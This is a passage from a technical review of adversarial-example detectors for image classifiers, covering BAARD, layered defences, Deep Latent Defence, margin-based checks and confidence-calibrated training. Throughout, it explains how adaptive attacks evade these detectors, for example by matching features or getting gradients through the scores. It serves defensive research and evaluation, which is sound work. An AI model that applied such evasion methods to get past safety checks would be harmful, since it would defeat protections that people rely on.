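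Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, built their rules from WordNet, a public database of English words. Their attacks hide an object from a classifier that lists everything in a picture. If an attack on a picture of a bicycle removes only the label "bicycle", the labels "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" remain without a specific vehicle to justify them, and the check detects the inconsistency. It caught 84% to 95% of attacks that changed the chosen label and held all others fixed.

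Their own attack first lists the labels that must change. To hide a bicycle, it removes "bicycle" and each broader label, unless another object in the picture still justifies that label. If a car is next to the bicycle, "vehicle" stays. PGD then changes every label on the list and holds the rest fixed. With a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, the attack hid the object in 93% to 100% of cases across three classifiers and two datasets, and the check detected none of them.

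The check used only the list of labels, so the attacker could choose an acceptable list in advance as the target. More detailed rules give the attacker more labels to control, but controlling several at once took only a tiny change to the input in these networks, which had no adversarial training. Neither study addresses whether the same holds for a robust classifier.

### BAARD's three scores

*BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) combines a range check with two plausibility checks. The idea comes from chemistry, where a model should refuse to make predictions about compounds too different from those in its training data. For images, all three checks use the features that the network computes after its convolutional layers. Let h be those features for the new image and ŷ the predicted label.

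1. The range score is the largest z-score of any feature, compared with training images of the predicted class: S₁ = max_i |h_i − μ_i| / σ_i.
2. The neighbour score S₂ is the average distance to the five nearest of 1,000 randomly chosen training images of the predicted class. The distance is the angle between two feature vectors divided by π, which is 0 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles.
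3. The output score compares the classifier's confidence with its confidence on similar images. The system finds the 100 nearest of 5,000 training images of any class and computes S₃ = |p_ŷ(x) − m| / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's confidence in ŷ on those 100 images.

A logistic regression, fitted to tell adversarial examples from clean images, combines the scores into one.

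Chang and colleagues compared BAARD with other detectors on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. They used an improved version of PGD that did not take the detectors into account. The low perturbation budgets were the smallest at which the attack fooled the classifier at least 95% of the time, 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm. The high budgets were at least twice as large and left visible marks. The table gives the share of attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate.

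| Detector | ℓ∞, low | ℓ∞, high | ℓ2, low | ℓ2, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAARD | 35% | 100% | 16% | 96% |
| Feature squeezing | 76% | 25% | 79% | 43% |
| The Odds are Odd | 95% | 0.2% | 96% | 3% |

BAARD's AUC was 0.99 at the high ℓ2 budget but only 0.70 at the low one. An attacker who kept the change small would fool the whole system about 80% of the time without knowing how the detector works.

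These results are also a reason to combine detectors. Refusing any image that either BAARD or feature squeezing flags would have caught at least 76% of the attacks in each of the four settings, with at most 10% false positives. Neither detector alone comes close to that in all four.

### Why the output score reverses

Chang and colleagues also measured each BAARD score separately as the budget grew. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC of the output score was below 0.5 at budgets of 0.6 and above, meaning that attacked images typically received less suspicious scores than clean ones.

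They attribute this to the classifier's growing confidence in its errors. In an invented example, a small attack gives a cat image 55% confidence for "dog", but most of its neighbours are still cats, whose confidence for "dog" averages 3% with a standard deviation of 6%. The output score is 8.7, which is very suspicious. A larger attack raises the confidence to 99% and moves the image's features among those of real dogs, where the average is 96% and the standard deviation 5%. The output score falls to 0.6. A clean but slightly unusual photograph of a dog, with 90% confidence and the same neighbours, scores higher, at 1.2.

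The range score rises at the same time, because a strong attack pushes some features far beyond their usual values. The combined detector can therefore still catch large attacks after the output score has failed. The neighbour score was similarly useful, and for ℓ∞ attacks either the neighbour score or the range score was enough on its own.

So as the budget changes, the range check and the output check each catch attacks that the other misses, but only because the attack keeps pushing inputs deeper into the wrong class. An attacker who knows about both scores can stop earlier or bring the extreme features back into range. The detector in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" relied on a similar opposition between two tests, and a simple binary search found images that passed both.

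### BAARD's own adaptive attack

Chang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the detector. Following the advice of Tramèr's group, they avoided adding up several awkward loss terms and instead made the attack imitate the nearest suitable training image. The attack reduces the difference between the two images and the difference between the classifier's outputs for them. They report that it fooled the classifier and could get past the range score or the output score, but not past all three scores together.

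This may not have been the strongest possible attack. The second term of the loss, as written, compares the two images, while the range and neighbour scores compare features. With a small perturbation budget, an attacker can't make a cat's pixels resemble a dog's, but may well be able to make the cat's features resemble the dog's. In the demonstration with extreme settings, the altered picture visibly turns into the target, which suggests that the attack was matching pixels.

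The evaluation also used only one weighting of the two terms, and the attack targeted a single nearby training image. An attacker could try hundreds of images and keep whichever one works.

Chang and colleagues chose imitation because they considered none of the three scores differentiable, but an attacker can get gradients from all of them. The z-scores are smooth functions of the features, apart from a few kinks. For the other two scores, the attacker can find the nearest neighbours, take one gradient step while holding them fixed, and then find them again.

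The results are AUC values at each budget, so they don't show the share of images on which an attack fools both the classifier and the detector. Language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* later reduced BAARD's accuracy to zero. They may have attacked a weaker version of the detector, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the original attack was too weak.

### The case for layers

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) argue that attackers who adapt can get around every published defence inside an AI system. They therefore recommend combining measures at different levels, so that no single defence has to be perfect. They regard measures in the network itself, such as adversarial training and input compression, as only the last line of defence.

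Most of their other measures don't involve inspecting the network. At a border crossing with automatic face recognition, an officer who watches several gates may notice a traveller wearing something strange that fools the software. Additional sensors can detect a false face or fingerprint. Several AI systems can process the same input and raise an alarm if they disagree. Each measure makes an attack harder, and an attacker who finds the AI system too hard to fool will look for an easier way in.

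When NIST announced an earlier edition of its guidance, it also warned that developers have no foolproof defence. The current edition, from March 2025, covers possible mitigations and the limits of some existing ones. Neither warning implies that combining several imperfect defences will produce a good one.

He and colleagues tested combinations of defences and found them little stronger than their parts. On handwritten digits, evading the feature-squeezing detector took a change only 23% larger than the one needed to defeat colour reduction alone.

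They also attacked a defence made of 21 digit classifiers. One covers all ten digits, and each of the others covers a subset, chosen according to which digits classifiers tend to confuse under attack. If all the classifiers that cover a digit agree on it, the system accepts the answer with full confidence. He and colleagues searched for changes to each image that made all the relevant classifiers agree on the same wrong digit. They succeeded for every image, with an average change 81% larger than for a single classifier.

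He and colleagues' verdict depends partly on how they judged attacks. They allowed changes of any size and asked whether people would notice the result. Under a fixed budget, an 81% increase in the change needed could protect many images. On CIFAR-10, the change needed was 0.21 without a defence, well below RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 0.60 with feature squeezing, which is above it. The three detectors they combined offer no such protection, because evading them took an average change of only 0.18. None of these classifiers had adversarial training either, so an attacker with a fixed budget would have needed little of it to fool them and could have used the rest to evade the checks.

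False alarms add up across checks, as they do across features. To keep the total at 5%, three independent checks can each refuse only 1.7% of clean images, so each misses more attacks. Xu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on images of digits. The best single squeezer caught every example of one attack that changes only a few pixels, but the combined detector, with its shared threshold, caught 94%.

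### What would make layers independent?

If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. Like a single detector's detection rate, this figure holds only for a fixed set of attacked images. Even if only one candidate in a million passes both checks, an adaptive attacker may be able to find it by following gradients. Statistical independence is therefore not enough. The checks must also conflict, meaning that changes that satisfy one make the other harder to satisfy, and no image within the budget satisfies both.

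Checks that depend on the same features are unlikely to conflict in this way. Suppose an attacker changes a cat picture until its features exactly match those of a dog photograph that BAARD accepts. The class scores depend only on those features, so the altered picture has the same confidence and energy as the dog photograph. It also has the same range score, neighbours and output score, so this one match defeats all three of BAARD's scores. Feature squeezing is somewhat more independent, because the match would also have to hold after smoothing and rounding.

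Separate networks help only if attacks don't transfer between them. Berghoff et al. recommend using different kinds of model, trained on data with little or no overlap, but call the expected benefit an intuition. Results from He et al. give some reason for caution. One of their detectors examined the picture itself, and another examined the classifier's inner layers. Of the images built to evade only the second detector, 51% also evaded the first. Of those built to evade only the first, 43% also evaded the second.

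Checking predictions against evidence from outside the image is more promising, because changing a camera image doesn't alter a radar echo or a map that shows a stop sign at the junction. Grok's comparison with other news reports had the same advantage. But a map may be out of date, an attacker may be able to fool the radar separately, and many image classifiers have no second source of evidence.

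To measure how much a check adds, developers can build attacks against each check alone and count how many also pass the others, as He and colleagues did. A high count shows that the checks overlap, but a low count proves little by itself. Developers therefore also need to attack the whole system with and without the new check, keeping the total false positive rate the same, and compare the smallest image change that succeeds in each case. If the new check hardly increases that change, it mainly adds another way for the system to reject clean images.

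## What changes when the checked classifier is adversarially trained?

An adversarially trained classifier is harder to fool, so fewer inputs can both fool it and pass a check. In the few published tests, adding a check to such a classifier stopped more attacks than adversarial training alone, even when the attacker knew about the check. But the gain was much smaller against informed attackers than against attackers who ignored the check, in tests that included both, and the informed attacks came from the checks' own developers. A combination of adversarial training and a special input encoding did worse than adversarial training alone when outside researchers attacked it.

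### The room left for the attacker

Range checks such as the Taboo Trap did best against large changes to the input, while adversarial training does best against small ones. An attacker who faces both needs a change large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to pass the check.

To succeed, an attack must change a given image enough to fool the classifier but not so much that it fails the check. In an invented example, fooling an ordinary classifier takes a change of at least 0.005, and the check rejects changes above 0.03, which leaves the attacker a wide range to choose from. If adversarial training raises the minimum to 0.04 and the check's limit stays the same, no change works. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.05 could have beaten either defence alone.

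Adversarial training should also make it harder for an adversarial image to imitate a clean image of another class, because small changes to the pixels no longer move the classifier's scores very far. Tramèr and colleagues expected this effect.

The argument has two weak points. The first is that r differs from image to image. Even with RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 network, r is within the usual ℓ∞ budget for about 20% of test images. For those images, the check has to catch small changes, which range checks do badly.

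The other is that s may rise along with r. A check measures how much a change to the pixels affects features or predictions, not how large the change is, and adversarial training reduces that effect. Suppose a feature normally stays below 1.4. A change that pushes it from 1.0 to 1.9 in an ordinary network might push it only to 1.2 in a robust one, where a range check would accept it. Wang and Liu found that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks move the class scores less than failed attacks do, which is consistent with this.

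### Mistakes that look real

Larger changes create a different difficulty. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein took an image, chose a class, and searched within a given ℓ2 distance for the version that made the classifier most confident in that class. With an ordinary network, the search produced noise. In one example, a change of 0.5 produced 100% confidence in "ship", though nothing in the picture resembled a ship.

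When networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, the search added features of the chosen class to the image, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, these features appeared at a distance of about 1.0, twice RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

A plausibility check has little basis for rejecting such a picture. If a cat now has a dog's muzzle and ears, the nearest training images may well be dogs, the features may lie in the usual range for dogs, and the predicted label may stay the same after smoothing. Augustin and colleagues argue that these images are no longer adversarial examples, because the true class has changed or become unclear.

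This limits the damage, because if a person also sees a dog, the attack is no longer hidden and the classifier's answer is arguably right. The dangerous images have enough dog features to fool the classifier and pass the check, but too few for a person to notice. Nobody has measured how many such images exist.

### Is confidence more informative after adversarial training?

Goodfellow's early adversarially trained network was highly confident in its errors, but later ones are less so. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures.

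Under PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so a confidence threshold would tend to reject correct answers and keep errors. The robust networks were less confident in their errors, and a threshold could separate many of them from correct answers. This fits with PGD being able, within its perturbation budget, to push an image deep into the wrong class of an ordinary network but often only just past the boundary of a robust one.

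The advantage mostly disappeared without PGD. Confidence was about equally informative in the robust and ordinary networks, both on clean images and under the Square Attack. This attack makes random changes within the budget until the label flips. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had overfitted to the kind of attack used in training. However, the ordinary networks also matched or exceeded the robust ones in accuracy under the Square Attack, which is surprising for networks with no defence and may mean that the attack was weak.

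None of these attacks was designed to produce high confidence in a wrong answer. PGD lowers the confidence in the correct label, and the remainder can be spread over several wrong classes. An attacker trying to pass a confidence threshold would target each wrong class in turn and keep the most confident result, so the published results probably overstate the separation somewhat.

Augustin and colleagues tested confidence on a different problem, detecting images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Each pair in the table gives the AUC for separating these images from normal test images, first with both unaltered and then after an attacker has changed each out-of-class image by up to 1.0 in the ℓ2 norm to raise the classifier's confidence.

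| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 / 0.016 | 0.889 / 0.574 | 0.956 / 0.836 |
| SVHN | 0.969 / 0.085 | 0.910 / 0.511 | 0.998 / 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.840 / 0.004 | 0.756 / 0.299 | 0.870 / 0.555 |

Adversarial training made confidence slightly less useful without an attack. Under attack, it made confidence much more useful than ordinary training did, but the result was still close to guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and worse on CIFAR-100.

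RATIO, their own method, adds unrelated images to adversarial training. It minimises

E_in [ max_δ L(y, x + δ) ] + λ · E_out [ max_δ L(u, x + δ) ],

where the first average runs over the normal training images with their labels y, and the second over unrelated images. The target u gives every class the same confidence, 10% each for ten classes. The training attack tries to make the network confident about an unrelated image, and the network learns to stay undecided. In one example, a change of 1.0 raised an adversarially trained network's confidence in "truck" from 26% to 99% on an unrelated image. A RATIO network's confidence in its own guess, "cat", rose only from 13% to 34%.

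The extra task did not reduce robustness. With a training budget of 0.5, RATIO reached 91.1% clean and 73.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.8% and 70.4% for adversarial training alone. But around normal test images, a RATIO network's confidence is much like an adversarially trained network's. Its advantage is in rejecting images that contain none of the classes it was trained on, which doesn't help with an attacked photograph of a cat, because the photograph still shows one of those classes.

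### Deep Latent Defence

In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) added a neighbour check to an adversarially trained network and tried to evade the combined defence. Counting neighbours directly on a network's features works poorly if Euclidean distance in the feature space is a poor indicator of class, so they built a space in which it is a better indicator.

1. Train the classifier adversarially with PGD and then freeze its weights.
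2. At an early layer, insert an encoder, which compresses the features to a short list of numbers (10 for handwritten digits, 100 for SVHN), and a decoder, which expands the list again and passes it to the rest of the classifier.
3. Train both, again on attacked images, so that the classifier still gives the correct label.
4. At the same time, pull images of the same class together in the compressed space and push images of different classes apart.
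5. Discard the decoder, and store the compressed training images that the network labelled correctly.

The fourth step uses a contrastive loss. For two images at distance D in the compressed space, the loss is ½D² if they share a class and ½·max(0, 1 − D)² if they don't, so it stops pushing images of different classes apart once the distance between them reaches 1.

For a new image, each encoder finds the ten nearest stored images and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. The system adds the counts and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold set on 750 clean images. The SVHN system has two encoders. If an attacked image of a 3 is classified as an 8, and seven neighbours in one encoder's space and five in the other's are not labelled 8, the total is 12 out of 20.

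The table gives the share of attacked images that the system either labelled correctly or refused. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for SVHN. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed budget.

| Attack | Digits, network alone | Digits, with check | SVHN, network alone | SVHN, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 95.6% | 98.4% | 65.6% | 94.6% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 79.7% |
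| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 11.7% | 96.1% | 3.2% | 99.4% |
| Adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 28.9% | 51.3% |

The Carlini–Wagner row is the strongest evidence that adversarial training and the check complement each other. The networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and almost always failed against this one, but the check caught nearly all the failures. However, the attack was not designed to evade the check.

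The adaptive attack targeted the check as well as the classifier, using a substitute for the neighbour count. It ran PGD until the label was wrong, found the centre of the new class in each compressed space, and then moved the image towards those centres while keeping the classifier's loss high. On SVHN, the check added 57 percentage points and caught 74% of the classifier's errors against plain PGD, compared with 22 points and 32% against the adaptive attack.

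A better attack would probably lower the 51.3% further. The adaptive attack fooled the classifier less often than plain PGD did, and using the better of the two results for each image could only help the attacker. The adaptive attack also targeted whichever wrong class PGD had reached, although another class might have been easier to reach in both spaces. A class centre may have few stored images near it, so imitating one well-placed training image might work better. As written, the attack's steps also omit the sign operation, the same omission that made the attacks on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" too weak.

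False alarms were also high. The SVHN system refused 10.0% of clean images. The classifier would have labelled about two-fifths of these wrongly anyway, so the system refused 6.0% of all clean images despite a correct label.

Zizzo and colleagues also found that encoders in deeper layers help less, because an attacked image's features look more like those of its new class in those layers. On SVHN, the second encoder raised detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 94.1% to 96.2%, but it also raised false alarms from 6.7% to 10.0%. This raises a concern about checks such as BAARD, which use features from near the end of the network.

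The experiment shows how much the check added to adversarial training. It doesn't show whether adversarial training made the check harder to evade, because there was no control with an ordinarily trained classifier.

### A check that depends on the margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Their check starts from a limit on how fast a network's class scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is L, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance d changes the list of class scores by a Euclidean distance of at most L·d.

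Suppose the network correctly labels a picture x as "cat", but an attack within the budget ε changes x into a picture x̂ that the network labels "dog". We call the margin q.

- On x, the score for cat is at least q(x) above the score for dog, because q(x) is the lead over the closest rival.
- On x̂, the score for dog is at least q(x̂) above the score for cat.
- The attack has therefore changed the difference between the two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
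- If the list of scores moves by a distance t, the difference between two of them changes by at most √2·t, which happens when one rises by t/√2 and the other falls by the same amount.

Since t is at most L·ε,

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

The system does not have access to x, but q(x) cannot be negative, so q(x̂) is at most √2·L·ε. A system that refuses every image with a margin up to this limit will refuse every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.71. A clean image with a margin of 1.0 passes, and no change within the budget could alter its label. The system would also refuse a clean image with a margin of 0.3, which would be a false alarm.

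For most deep networks, nobody can compute a value of L small enough to be useful. On a network built to have L = 1, the rule rejected every attack at a budget of 0.5, but it also rejected 58.5% of clean images.

For other networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. The system runs its own ten-step attack on the incoming image z, within the budget, and stops if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q(z′) be the lead of z's label on z′, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate is

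L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 · ε ).

The check then uses q(z′) in place of the unknown clean margin and refuses the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε. The right-hand side equals q(z) − q(z′), so q(z) cancels and the condition becomes q(z′) ≤ 0, which means the system refuses an image if its own attack can change the label.

If an attacker changes a cat picture by at most ε so that the classifier labels it "dog", the original picture is still within ε of the attacked image and has a different label. A good enough search from the attacked image will therefore always find a change of at most ε that turns the label back to "cat".

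The same search also rejects every clean image whose label it can change, which at larger budgets means nearly all clean images in an ordinary network. Adversarial training reduces these rejections by making the labels harder to change. The table shows results for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, with and without ℓ2 adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. The results use a refined version of the check, which also uses a nearby image with a larger margin and, according to its formula, rejects slightly more images.

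| ℓ2 budget | Clean images refused, ordinary network | Clean images refused, trained network | PGD attacks refused, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 99.6% |

Training on images with random noise also helped, but less than adversarial training. With noise training at a budget of 0.5, the checks still refused 51.5% of clean images.

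The large fall from 93.6% to 32.2% mostly reflects the trained network's robustness. Robust accuracy with refusal counts only accepted clean images, and this system accepts a clean image only if a ten-step attack fails to change its label. The classifier would have withstood an attack on most of these images without the check, so the check adds little to that score. The check does turn wrong answers under attack into refusals, which is useful where a wrong answer is dangerous, but the system then refuses about a third of clean images even without an attacker.

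The published results also don't include a test of the adversarially trained network against the detector-aware attack, which maximizes the margin of a wrong label. The 99.6% for that network comes from ordinary PGD. On the ordinary VGG16, the detector-aware attack fooled the classifier on 98.5% of images at a budget of 0.5, and the check refused all of them. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attacks got past both the classifier and the refined check.

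This gap matters because adversarial training makes labels harder to change, which hampers the defender's search for the original label as well as the attack. An attacker could look for images whose original label the search doesn't recover in ten steps. The simpler check already shows signs of this problem, since at a budget of 0.05 it refused every PGD image on the ordinary network but only 92% on the adversarially trained one.

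The check would also need improvement before it could be used at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because an ℓ∞ version on the ordinary network refused 90.5% of clean images at a budget of only 2/255.

### When the addition spoils the training

Thermometer encoding changes the form of the classifier's input but doesn't reject any inputs. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one per threshold, where a digit is 1 if the value exceeds that threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel value by 8/255 flips at most one digit, and often none.

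The encoding has no useful gradient, so its developers wrote a special attack for it and used that attack in adversarial training. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that an attack using a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced this accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% to 50% accuracy.

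In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples computed on a different network lowered the classifier's accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack did. An attacker with full access to the classifier should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack was too weak.

The training images had come from the same weak attack, so the network never learned to resist the changes that a stronger attack finds. ME-Net probably lost robustness in the same way. PixelDefend, which replaces the input with a similar but more typical image before classifying it, neither reduced nor improved the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

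A check added after training can't weaken the classifier this way, because the weights stay the same. Training the classifier and its check together brings back the risk, because the attack used in training then has to be strong against both.

### The closest thing to a test of all three

No published test appears to attack a defense that combines adversarial training, a range check and a plausibility check. BAARD has both kinds of check, but its developers used a classifier without adversarial training. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its detector checks both internal features and predictions, but the feature test looks for disagreement between layers, not for values that are out of range.

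The feature test uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. Attacks on ordinary networks often make the features jump at one or a few layers, and the reconstruction fails there. The suspicion score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

The output test slightly transforms the image. The developer tunes the transformations on clean images so that they change the features but hardly affect the prediction. An image is suspicious if its prediction changes a lot relative to its features. The detector converts both scores to a common scale, squares them and adds them, so an image can also fail if this relative change is unusually small.

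Yun and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and adding the detector's score to the loss with a weight λ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The detector's threshold was meant to reject 5% of clean images. The system withstood the attack on 21% to 23% of the images labelled correctly beforehand with an ordinary network, and on 93% to 94% with an adversarially trained one.

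They list similar increases for two earlier detectors at a 25% false positive rate, from 19% to 93% for BEYOND and from 19% to 75% for one by Mao and colleagues. The comparison doesn't include the trained network on its own, so we can't tell how much of the 93% comes from the detector. As a rough guide, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 57% of its correct answers under PGD at the same budget.

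A measurement by Yun and colleagues supports the idea that the attacker's goals conflict. For 1,000 images that fooled the classifier, they compared the direction that increases the error with the direction that lowers the feature score. The median cosine between the two directions was −0.76, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images.

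The attack may still have been too weak. The system usually did worst at λ = 1, the largest weight Yun and colleagues tried, so a larger weight might have done more damage. They list stronger optimisation and repeated restarts as future work.

Another of their comparisons does include the classifier's own accuracy under the adaptive attack for three adversarially trained networks. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

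| Network alone | With detector | Wrong answers refused | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 77.4% | 76% | 22% |
| 12.7% | 74.6% | 71% | 15% |
| 55.9% | 83.1% | 62% | 82% |

The detector added 27 points for the most robust network, a substantial gain if it holds against better attacks. On the two weak networks, the detector mostly refused attacked images that the classifier had got wrong, but on the robust one it refused a larger share of the correctly classified images than of the misclassified ones.

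One would expect this if the images that fool a robust classifier look more normal than the ones that don't. Another possible explanation is that the totals probably include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and on those the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to evade the detector. Counting only the images that the network classifies correctly when clean would distinguish the two explanations.

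## Can the classifier and its check be trained together?

The classifier and its check can be trained together, but on CIFAR-10 joint training has added little or nothing to ordinary adversarial training once researchers tested it with strong attacks. Training on attacks helps a separate detector more. In a November 2026 study, detectors that had never seen informed attacks in training accepted nearly all of them, while a detector trained on such attacks accepted a little over half.

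### Confidence that fades with distance

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident in the correct label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why its protection ends abruptly outside the budget. High confidence is hard to extend sensibly to images unlike any in training, and the network may be just as confident in a wrong label for those images. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. A confidence threshold can then reject attacked images.

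The method changes two parts of ordinary adversarial training. The first is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that gives any wrong class the most confidence:

max_δ max_{k≠y} p_k(x + δ).

Ordinary PGD only lowers the confidence in the correct class, which can produce images that a threshold would reject anyway.

The other change is the target that the network learns for each attacked image. It is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and a uniform prediction, with weight 1 − λ, where

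λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

With K classes, the target confidence in the correct class is therefore λ + (1 − λ)/K. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For ten classes, this gives the following targets:

| Size of the change, as a share of the budget | λ | Correct class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 64% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 41% | 7% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 15% | 9% |
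| 50% | 0.001 | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The target falls steeply close to the original image and is almost flat from half the budget onwards. Stutz and colleagues expect the network to extend the flat part beyond the budget, where it has seen no training images. Half of each batch is clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network still learns to classify. Stutz and colleagues allowed at most 1% false alarms, which gave a confidence threshold of about 0.6 on SVHN.

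The fading target can also avoid some of the usual loss of clean accuracy. Suppose the data contain only two images with different labels, exactly one budget apart, and 30% of inputs are the first image. Adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the network does best by always predicting the more common label, which is wrong for 30% of clean inputs. Confidence-calibrated training uses the correct label as the target at each point, and a uniform prediction as the target when the other image is attacked and moved there. The correct label therefore has more support at both points, and the network makes no errors on clean inputs.

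Stutz and colleagues compared the method with adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images, and gave both networks a confidence threshold. They ran up to seven kinds of attack with many restarts and kept the most successful attack on each image. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 among the test images that could pass the threshold.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
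|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, budget 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, budget 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% |

The new method did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network against the attack used in training, but much better against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks that were not used to train either network. It also rejected every image an attacker had built from random noise, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them. On SVHN, the new method did better against the training attack too, with an error of 39.1% compared with 56.0%.

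On SVHN, the best single run of any attack on Stutz and colleagues' network reached an error of only 23.6%, but combining the best results from all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack. But if different runs succeed on different images, a better search may well succeed on many more.

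### What stronger attacks found

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built a better attack. It also maximises confidence in a wrong class, but it tries three fixed step sizes for each image instead of adjusting one during the run. It takes about 3,000 steps per image, compared with 10,000 when they ran the original attack. The table gives robust accuracy with refusal for confidence-calibrated networks.

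| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 (used in training) | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (used in training) | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (used in training) | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

On colour images, most of the apparent protection at the larger budget was due to a weak original attack. In the same study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with no check scored 47.6% at the smaller budget and 10.8% at the larger one, better than the confidence-calibrated network at both. On digits, the confidence-calibrated network kept a real advantage at the larger budget, where the adversarially trained network scored zero.

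The original attack probably had weak results because the flat target leaves PGD almost no gradient to follow. The training may have hidden some adversarial examples instead of removing them, as many early defences did.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drop with an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. For a confidence-calibrated network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on accepted images fell from 51.7% under PGD to 34.2% under this attack. For a network trained with TRADES and given a confidence threshold, accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

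Neither study retested confidence-calibrated training at an ℓ2 budget of 2, where it had looked best. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Pang and colleagues found it slightly worse than adversarial training with a confidence threshold (67.1% compared with 69.1%).

### Predicting the confidence in the correct label

Pang and colleagues wanted to reject misclassified images instead of attacked ones, because an adversarially trained network labels many attacked images correctly. The ideal quantity for this is the confidence the network gives to the correct label, which they call true confidence. If the system accepts only predictions with more than 50% confidence, true confidence separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. It is above 50% when the prediction is correct and below 50% when it is wrong, because the wrong class then has more than half of the total confidence.

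Of course, nobody knows the correct label when the system is in use. Pang and colleagues therefore add a small network that reads the classifier's features and outputs a factor A between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

r(x) = A(x) · max_k p_k(x).

They train the classifier and the small network together on attacked images, with an extra loss that pulls r towards the true confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The ideal factor is 1 when the prediction is correct. If the classifier gives an attacked cat picture 70% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", the ideal factor is 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29, which lowers r to 0.20.

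They prove that the factor doesn't have to be exact. Suppose A is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the system accepts only predictions with confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). Then r is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.2, the confidence must exceed 0.556. Take a confidence of 0.6:

- If the prediction is correct, A is at least 0.9, so r is at least 0.54.
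- If it is wrong, the correct class has at most 0.4, so the ideal factor is at most 0.667. The actual factor is then at most 0.767, and r at most 0.46.

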